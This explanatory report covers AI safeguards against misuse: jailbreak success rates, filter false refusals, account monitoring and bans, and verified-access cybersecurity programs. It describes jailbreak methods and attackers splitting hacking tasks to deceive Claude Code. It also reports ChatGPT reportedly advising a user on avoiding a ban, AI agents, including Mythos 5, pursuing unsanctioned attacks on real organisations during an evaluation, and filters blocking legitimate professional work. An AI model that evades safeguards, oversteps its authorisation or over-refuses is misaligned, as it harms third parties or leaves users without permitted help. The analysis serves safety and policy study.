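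After more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody had got all eight questions answered in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop ordinary attackers, but weaker evidence that they stop the best ones. Paid testers hadn't managed this against the two-stage version either, but experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

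### How long the limits hold

In 2024, the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested four language models with simple attacks. The models gave harmful responses 90% to 100% of the time when testers repeated the same attack patterns five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, but some took much longer to find. The institute compared two models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older one with a publicly known vulnerability. The newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Both attacks worked on most requests (98% for the older model and 89% for the newer),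 so the improvement was mostly in the effort needed to find a working attack. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

Progress was uneven between developers and between subjects. Of two recent models from different developers, one took 30 minutes to break on biological requests and the other took more than ten times as long. A single model took about five hours to break on biology and 10 minutes on another subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the institute's red team (its group of in-house attackers), attributes this gap to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of subjects. A model can therefore have safety documentation that describes strong safeguards, yet people may post its toxic answers on social media within days.

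In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

An independent comparison was more favorable to the leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models in July for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random and 500 with expert guidance, all from widely available techniques. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects, which included biology and hacking.

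| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Against the two weaker models, an expert-guided attack was more likely to be universal than a random one, by a factor of about 12 for Grok 4.5 and about 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expertise made no difference against the other two. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that the costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not its market price.

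The zeros are consistent with the institute's results because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, such as the institute's automated technique. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore seem able to withstand someone who tries known tricks, but perhaps not a specialist who works on one model for days.

The comparison also suggests that a model's resistance to jailbreaks can improve in one subject without improving in others. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 but none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, they found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3.

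Contests measure how often a single attempt succeeds. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models for prizes. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 0.3% of attempts in November 2026 succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would need about 231 attempts for a 50% chance of success against the most resistant model and about 6 against the least resistant. Real attackers may need fewer because they learn from their failures, but each failure also leaves a record that reviewers could notice.

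Most participants in Gray Swan's contest data, which covers 26 models, never broke a model, while 1,179 of the 4,508 did so at least once. Gray Swan also tests newly released models itself, using jailbreaks that seek help with weapons. These succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4% of attempts on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological ones, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

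Measured failure rates depend heavily on the test. The networking company Cisco attacked 15 models with single messages and with conversations that continued after a refusal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2.19% of the time with single messages and 11.16% in conversations. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. Three Amazon models failed less often in conversations than with single messages. Turning on the reasoning mode of one Grok model cut its failure rate in conversations by about 45 percentage points. Since a developer can choose the test that suits its model, readers can learn very little from a success rate published without the details of the attack.

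An attacker who fails with one model can also try another, so a strong filter may only send people to a competitor with weaker safeguards. This matters less when the best-defended model is also the most capable, because the attacker then has to settle for less help. The AI Security Institute argues that delaying attackers' access to the most capable help is valuable, even though the delay is temporary. A model with a given ability quickly becomes cheaper to build, and eventually that ability will be available without safeguards. In the meantime, defenders can use the strongest models to prepare.

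### Which honest users get blocked

A filter that stops one request in 2,000 is harmless for most people. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in just under 5% of sessions on average at launch. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's filters also covered hacking, with a much wider safety margin. A session can also contain many requests. A filter that stopped one request in 500 at random would interrupt about 6% of sessions with 30 requests each.

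Both numbers are averages over all users, but the blocks are concentrated in a few professions. Someone who uses the model to write marketing copy may never see one, while a biologist who tried Fable 5 in its first weeks would have had almost every biology query blocked. Anthropic deliberately launched the model this way, and says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the alternative was to hold it back from everyone for weeks or months.

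In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology filter with expert advice, describing acceptable uses in more detail, and retrained the filter. Biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company says the filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. If so, most of the earlier blocks did little for safety beyond letting Anthropic release the model before it had a more precise filter. Patients can now ask about lab results, and doctors get more help with clinical work. But virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, and Anthropic says the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

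Fable 5's filters also block penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems, exploit development, and work on bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that these activities are part of security professionals' daily work, but intends to block them until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

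These blocks are easy to miss in a developer's statistics. Anthropic uses "false positive" for a block that the filter wasn't intended to make. If a filter blocks a legitimate request from a penetration tester with a signed contract, that is a false refusal by the definition used here, but Anthropic wouldn't count it as a false positive if the filter worked as designed. A developer could therefore report a false-positive rate of zero even if its model were useless to penetration testers.

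Filters can also reduce performance on tasks outside the subjects they guard. Anthropic sells the same model under two names, Claude Fable with strict safeguards and Claude Mythos with looser ones for approved users, which makes the safeguards' effect on performance unusually easy to measure. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post based on Anthropic's own results, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap by lowering performance on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

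Anthropic has since relaxed some of these limits. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, so it should help the programmer who wants to check their own program. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), its filters cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than those of the less capable Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement of one model with two levels of safeguards.

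Researchers also test for false refusals with harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. These tests are good at revealing when a model reacts to words instead of meaning. They overstate how often ordinary users are wrongly refused, because every question is chosen to be tricky. They also tend to miss wrongful refusals of professionals such as penetration testers, whose requests may match an attacker's word for word.

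### Softer alternatives to a refusal

A refusal doesn't help an honest user, so developers have looked for responses that withhold only the dangerous part. OpenAI introduced one such approach, "safe completions", with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier refusal training taught models to judge the request and then either comply or decline. Safe-completion training instead scores the answer, rewarding helpfulness and penalizing dangerous content, with larger penalties for more serious content. For example, a model asked how a disease spreads through a building might explain airflow and give advice on ventilation, but not explain how to release a pathogen.

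This method suits dual-use subjects, where the model can't identify who is asking. OpenAI reported that the method made its models more helpful and their remaining mistakes less severe. But like refusal, it is trained behavior that a jailbreak may get around. A patient attacker might also collect several acceptable answers that are more useful together than separately.

Anthropic instead passes blocked requests to a weaker model. At launch, Fable 5's blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5. Attackers get only what the weaker model would have given them anyway, so the filter has to protect only the stronger model's additional abilities. Honest users still get an answer, so false alarms do less harm, which may be one reason Anthropic was willing to accept so many.

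Sending blocked requests to a weaker model can confuse users, however. Anthropic says it notifies users when it blocks a request to Fable 5, but many still concluded in July 2026 that the model had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking company then found, according to paddo, that the model's weights hadn't changed and that a filter was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The weaker model can also be easier to attack. In Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, paddo reports, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A developer that uses this design therefore has to defend both models.

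### What a jailbreak rate leaves out

Testers usually count an attack as successful when the model gives an answer it should have withheld. The AI Security Institute cautions that such an answer may not indicate risk, because it could be wrong or too technical for a novice to use.

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult multiple-choice science questions, with and without two of the attacks that had beaten the 2025 filters. Its accuracy was 74.2% without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, where guessing would give about 25%. An attacker using the second method would have got past the filter but received mostly wrong answers. But the universal jailbreaks the institute found caused little loss of accuracy, so a developer can't count on jailbreaks making answers worse.

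A correct answer also adds little if the attacker could easily have got it elsewhere. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in finding that the jailbreak was minor, but others can repeat a test on publicly available models. If the finding is right, everyone lost access to the model for weeks because of a jailbreak that gave attackers almost nothing new.

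The severity scale Anthropic drafted afterward takes this into account. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner already detects it. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry-wide scale modeled on the one security teams use to rate software flaws, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

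A success rate doesn't measure how many people are trying. If 3% of attempts succeed, 100 attempts a year would produce about three dangerous answers, and a million would produce 30,000. Contest participants also differ from real attackers. They attack models for hours because they enjoy it or hope to win money, and they don't risk arrest if they succeed. A real attacker may have less skill and more to fear, but could also have a stronger motive and months to keep trying.

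There is little public evidence on the number of misuse attempts. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. Five is a small number for such a widely used product, but it includes only cases that Anthropic noticed and chose to publish. The scientists' requests would also have been especially hard to tell from legitimate research.

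## Monitoring use and banning accounts

A blocking filter has to decide within seconds, usually from a single conversation. Monitoring lets a developer compare what an account does over days or weeks and catch misuse that no single request would reveal, but the developer acts only after the model has answered.

### From a flag to a ban

The process starts with a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so developers rely on programs called classifiers to find likely violations. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), its classifiers are Claude models fine-tuned or instructed to detect particular kinds of violation. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for a different kind of harm.

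A single flag is weak evidence of misuse, so the developer groups activity by account. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request, hoping one gets through. Hundreds of versions from one account are strong evidence of a deliberate attempt, even though any one of them could be an honest user's clumsy question.

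Many businesses use a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send it requests. Anthropic warns these customers when violations across their whole API account pass certain thresholds. A company whose app has thousands of users could therefore get a warning because of violations by a few of them.

A flag may then go to a human reviewer. Anthropic previously agreed to store nothing for some businesses, but it now keeps their conversations with its most capable models. It says that no employee can read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in some cases, such as after an automatic flag, and a log that they can't alter records each access.

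Anthropic can warn, suspend or ban a user. It can also put a whole organization on hold because of unusual activity, and members can then request a review. Banned users can still log in to appeal or delete their data.

The last step is to tell the authorities. US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child abuse or exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse (Anthropic, 2026). About five in six came from matching an upload to a known image, which requires little judgment. Threats of violence are harder to assess because a reviewer has to guess whether someone who writes about a shooting is planning one, writing a novel or just upset. A mistaken report can send police to an innocent person's home.

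### What developers keep, and for how long

No one can review an account's history unless someone has stored it. The table draws on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* for consumers, and on Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's equivalent page for businesses.

| Customer | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
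| Claude API with a zero-retention agreement | None after the answer | Up to 2 years |
| Claude Fable 5 and later top models, business use | 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| OpenAI API, standard terms | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm |
| OpenAI API with a zero-retention agreement | None in the monitoring logs | Suspected child abuse images |

Anthropic keeps classifier scores for flagged consumer chats for up to seven years. It also keeps classifier results for customers with zero-retention agreements.

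When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models, arguing that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, struggled to use the models on those terms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption for eligible customers while the company introduces an alternative. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption in response to misuse. OpenAI can similarly end a customer's exemption for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risk.

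### What the ban figures measure

For each six-month period, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it banned, appeals it received, and bans it overturned. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
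| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

The total for early 2026 is almost eight times what Anthropic (2026) reported for the previous six months. The company does not explain the increase, which could reflect more users, better detection, stricter rules or a wave of fake accounts.

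These totals don't measure misuse, because Anthropic also bans people for breaching its terms of service or for using Claude from a country where it doesn't offer the service. They can therefore include someone in Shanghai who only wanted help with a spreadsheet. The later totals may also include bans that the earlier ones left out. For late 2024, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy as grounds for a ban, and it did the same for early 2025.

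The 2026 figure works out to about 63,000 bans a day. If each review took five minutes, reviewing them all would have required about 650 people working eight hours every day. Most bans are presumably automated, and for many users the appeal may be the first time a person looks at the case.

The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled, from 3.3% to 10.6%. Reviewers may have become more lenient, but it seems more likely that Anthropic made more mistakes per ban as the number of bans grew. The error rate for all bans is probably lower than 10.6%, because users who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. It is probably at least 0.37%, the share of bans that were reversed (42,000), since only about 3.5% of banned users appealed and some innocent users give up without appealing.

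Comparable totals for OpenAI and Google are hard to find. OpenAI reports on misuse mostly through case studies of particular operations, which describe attackers' methods but not how often OpenAI bans the wrong people.

### When misuse is rare, most flags are wrong

Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to misusers. Its detector flags 99% of misusers' accounts and 0.1% of honest users' accounts, which comes to 99 misusers and about 1,000 honest users. If the developer banned every flagged account, it would ban about ten honest users for each misuser.

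Human review helps, but reviewers make mistakes too. If they confirm 90% of the flagged misusers and clear 95% of the honest users, the developer bans 89 misusers and 50 honest users. More than a third of the bans are still wrong, and 11 misusers keep their accounts.

The developer could also wait for several flags before acting. This works well when false alarms are random, because a detector that wrongly flags an odd joke once probably won't do it three times in a week. But people whose jobs resemble misuse, such as penetration testers and virologists, set off the detector every day for the same reason and may collect flags as fast as an attacker.

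The result depends heavily on how common misuse is. If 10,000 of the million accounts belonged to misusers, the same detector would flag 9,900 of them and 990 honest users' accounts, so 91% of its flags would be correct. Automatic bans should therefore be much more accurate against common offenses such as spam than against rare ones such as weapons development.

### How late the sanction comes

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

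The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked ordinary on their own. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations a second. This sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. It doesn't say when the campaign started, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took. But even ten days is a long time in an attack this fast. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude went from scanning a target to exploring its internal systems in one to four hours, and a human spent only two to ten minutes on the work. In another, Claude copied and sorted the contents of a database in two to six hours.

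The bans also could not undo the break-ins. The group appears to have passed its access to some networks on to other teams, who may not have needed Claude. But Anthropic used what it learned to improve its classifiers that detect hacking and began work on earlier detection, so monitoring this group may help block later attackers.

Influence campaigns unfold more slowly, which gives the developer more time. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian campaign and an Iranian one. The Russian operators ran a fake research center in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Iranian network used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence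 ops busted*).

These bans also came after some of the damage. The operators used ChatGPT to write internal reports, which claimed that news outlets had picked up their false stories and that a member of the European Parliament had responded to one. OpenAI investigated these claims and found that stories placed in established media seemed to have reached more people than posts from fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

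Refusals might not have stopped much of this. The Russian accounts seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors, which most filters would classify as harmless, and much of the center's published material was original research by its staff. But because ChatGPT answered, the operators described their own campaigns to OpenAI, which kept records and could then expose operations that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. If ChatGPT had refused their first requests, OpenAI would have had much less evidence.

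The third case shows that early detection isn't enough. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence in June 2025 and banned the account, but it didn't alert the police. The ban evidently didn't end the attacker's access. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says that ChatGPT reportedly gave the shooter tips on avoiding another ban.

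Several lawsuits allege that OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the police and that others in the company overruled them. The suits described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) blame the global affairs team, and OpenAI denies the claims. British Columbia's suit, filed on September 21, blames chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders, according to *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

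A ban was unlikely to deter someone prepared to die, so the record of the conversations could have helped only if someone had acted on it. Whether OpenAI should have called the police depends partly on the arithmetic above. Many people write about guns and killing, and very few of them kill anyone, so a rule broad enough to catch every case like this one would send police to many innocent people. A narrower rule might still have caught this case. If the lawsuits are right, trained employees had read these conversations and found them alarming enough to report. Companies that face such suits will probably report more users, including more innocent ones.

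### Why a ban is a weak penalty

A ban matters only to someone who can't easily replace the account. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that the company exposed in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI banned another set of accounts linked to the operation. The operators were also using other companies' tools to make videos.

Larger organizations can prepare for bans. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a practice known as distillation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, puts the number of accounts at about 24,000, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges each.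 Losing a hundred of these accounts would cut capacity by less than half a percent, so bans do little to disrupt an operation this large unless they come very quickly.

Others rent access through intermediaries. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes "transfer station" services that relay requests through Claude accounts abroad. To detect this, Anthropic looks for clues such as the time zone on a user's computer. Relays also make it harder to judge an account by its history, because that history may combine requests from many people. If Anthropic closes one relay, the relay's customers can move to another.

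Some attackers steal the login details of legitimate businesses. These accounts have a good history and belong to paying customers, so banning them mostly hurts the victims.

Someone who misuses a model can also switch to another one. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. A few weeks later the user returned to edit a report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead, probably with Chinese models running on local machines. Switching models gets around both refusals and bans, although in this case OpenAI learned what had happened because the user came back.

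If certainty of punishment deters people more than severity, as the research on drivers suggests, developers would gain more from catching misuse quickly and reliably than from punishing it more harshly. Closing the account is already about the worst a company can do, apart from calling the police or suing.

The same ban can be severe for an honest customer. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an online complaint that appears to be unverified, a customer describes a whole organization losing access. The customer didn't know why and wondered whether conversations about fertilizer were the cause. A separate API account kept running and generated a renewal bill, but the administrators couldn't view its usage or billing because the ban covered their email addresses. A day and a half after appealing, they had received no reply. A business that has built its work around one model has no spare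 accounts, so a wrongful ban may harm it far more than a justified ban harms an attacker.

Identity checks, which make accounts harder to replace, would also give the developer more information about every honest user.

### Privacy

Monitoring across conversations requires storing users' messages, including questions about illnesses, divorces, legal trouble and unreleased products. An employee could misuse these records, a hacker could steal them or a government could demand them. A blocking filter also has to read messages, but it doesn't have to store them after checking them.

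When misuse is rare and most flags are wrong, most of the conversations that a developer keeps longer because of a flag belong to honest people. Flagged users can also lose some control over their data. Even if they have opted out of model training, Anthropic may use their flagged conversations to improve its models for purposes such as safety research and detecting harmful content, according to a privacy policy clause quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

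Developers can make monitoring less intrusive in several ways. One is to look for patterns across many users without reading anyone's conversations, as Anthropic does when it analyzes summaries in bulk. An analyst could learn from these summaries that a new kind of scam is spreading without knowing who asked about it. This is enough to improve a filter, but banning someone requires tracing the pattern back to an account.

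OpenAI and Anthropic have designed systems for businesses that monitor individual accounts without showing the contents to the developer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduces Private Safety Processing, in which software examines related requests together. The records stay on the customer's systems or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns its type and severity and can take action against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can share the contents if it wants to appeal.

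Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can keep the monitoring records in the customer's cloud account and sends flags directly to the customer. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 businesses helped with the design. Many of them work under rules about who may see legal files or unpublished financial information, and they wanted their own trained staff to do any human review.

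Sending flags to the customer should work well against a thief with a stolen password or an employee acting alone, since the customer wants to stop them too. It's a weaker safeguard when the customer is the one misusing the model. OpenAI's design still gives OpenAI enough information to act, but it may have to ban a customer without seeing what the customer did. Abuse detection could also be less accurate. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, lets some customers opt out of human review and warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately.

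Anthropic designed its system for businesses, and OpenAI's doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A bank can therefore keep its employees' questions hidden from the developer, but a person asking about a medical problem at home can't.

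## Verified access for checked users

A developer often can't tell from the text of a request whether the sender is honest, so verified access relies on information from outside the conversation. The public gets a model with strict limits. The developer lifts some of those limits for users who show who they are and what work they do, and keeps monitoring those users.

The checks also make a ban a stronger penalty. Someone with an ordinary account can often open another, but replacing an approved account takes a new identity document or a new company with a plausible history. If an approved user attacks someone, the developer can give the police a name. The drawback is that approval can take weeks.

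### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which raised fears that AI would hack software before anyone had secured it. Under Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the program started with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. Those that joined in June included power, water, healthcare and communications companies.

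Anthropic then widened access in stages. In August, it offered defenders the cybersecurity abilities of a later model, Mythos 5, through security companies' products and set aside $35 million in usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In October, it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously loosened safeguards only on its Opus and Sonnet models. An independent researcher with a paid subscription can now apply to use a newer Mythos model than the one Anthropic gave to about 50 organizations in April.

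### How an application works

OpenAI runs a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it now calls Daybreak. The table shows the tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI offered around the start of December 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organizations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming suspected flaws | Two days |
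| Anthropic, Red Team | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and adult individuals | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals from the newest models, and access to specialized cybersecurity models | Not stated |

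Anthropic first checks the applicant's identity. An individual needs a physical passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes their security work. The Defense tier requires little more than this and basic account security.

Applicants for the Red Team tier must show that breaking into systems is their job. A testing firm can do this with a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw listed in CVE, the standard public catalog of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such credentials must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two testers with professional certifications. It also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company that tests its own systems must name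 the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. Anthropic and the US government together review every organization for the Specialized tier.

Both companies also set rules for account security, because an approved account is worth stealing. Anthropic's Red Team members must attest, among other things, that they use company-controlled devices and run background checks. OpenAI requires individual members to log in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* also describes a government ID check for these members.

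Members usually give up some privacy. Anthropic requires data retention and, by default, lets people review conversations that its software flags. Organizations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. OpenAI handles retention separately from approval. A customer with zero data retention has to set up Private Safety Processing, the encrypted monitoring system, to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most restricted cybersecurity model.

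Approved users often don't get access until someone turns it on. An administrator at an approved company chooses which employees get it, and Anthropic allows up to 75 people in the Red Team tier and 25 in the Specialized tier. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, users have to switch Daybreak on, or their requests get the standard safeguards.

Anthropic gives every tier its strongest models and varies the kinds of work they will do, while OpenAI mostly varies which models have looser safeguards. An individual with Daybreak Blue, for example, still gets the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Sol. If OpenAI approves the wrong person, the damage is limited to what an older model can do. But an honest researcher working alone must also use the older model for work that the newer one refuses.

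### What stays blocked and how access ends

Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic's approval e-mail, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), also lists command-and-control infrastructure, which attackers use to direct machines they have taken over, as forbidden. The program doesn't loosen the safeguards on other subjects, such as biology. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block approved users' work even when their tier allows it.

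Approval covers work on the member's own systems, as well as independent research within the rules of a bug bounty. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. This rule makes sense given the "transfer station" services that resell access to Claude, because an approved company that passed requests along could let people use the model without being checked.

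Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. The approval e-mail limits members to the uses they described when applying, so a company that said it would analyze malware could lose its access for writing exploits. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

People can also lose access without misusing it. OpenAI may revoke a person's approval if their account no longer has a qualifying security key, and they then have to verify their identity again. In one case, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue members. It apologized, but they had to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

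### What is known about the results

The best available figures are for flaws that defenders found. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) gives a total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws, about a quarter, have so far received a high or critical rating.

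Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because the survey covered a limited number of partners. This could be right, but the partners who answered may be the ones who found the most flaws. It's also unclear how many of the flaws a publicly available model would have found, so the total can't show how much defenders gained from having a restricted model.

Finding a flaw protects no one until someone fixes it. Anthropic (2026) launched a wider program for defenders in October, acknowledging that Glasswing had found many vulnerabilities but hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough. The new program includes free, regular security scans for open-source projects.

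Much less is known about how well the checks work. Glasswing had about 200 partners in June, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the current membership of its verification program, the share of applications it approves or how long applicants actually wait. In October, Anthropic aimed to respond within seven business days, but a target gives only a rough idea of the actual wait.

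The most important gap is that there also seem to be no published figures on misuse by approved users. The case for verified access depends on approved users misusing the model much less often than other people would with the same access. A developer could provide some evidence by publishing how many approvals it has withdrawn for misuse, but that count would leave out any attacks that looked like authorized tests.

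OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse. The Chinese group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 told the model that it worked for legitimate security firms. Today the group would have to prove that claim to get penetration testing unblocked, which would stop many criminals. A government, however, could register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers. The Russian operators who used ChatGPT made a similar effort when they set up a fake research center.

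Identity checks also don't prevent harm the user never intended. The AI Security Institute, about as trustworthy a user as a developer could find, disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organizations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. The institute later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software they rely on.

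### An engineer's complaint

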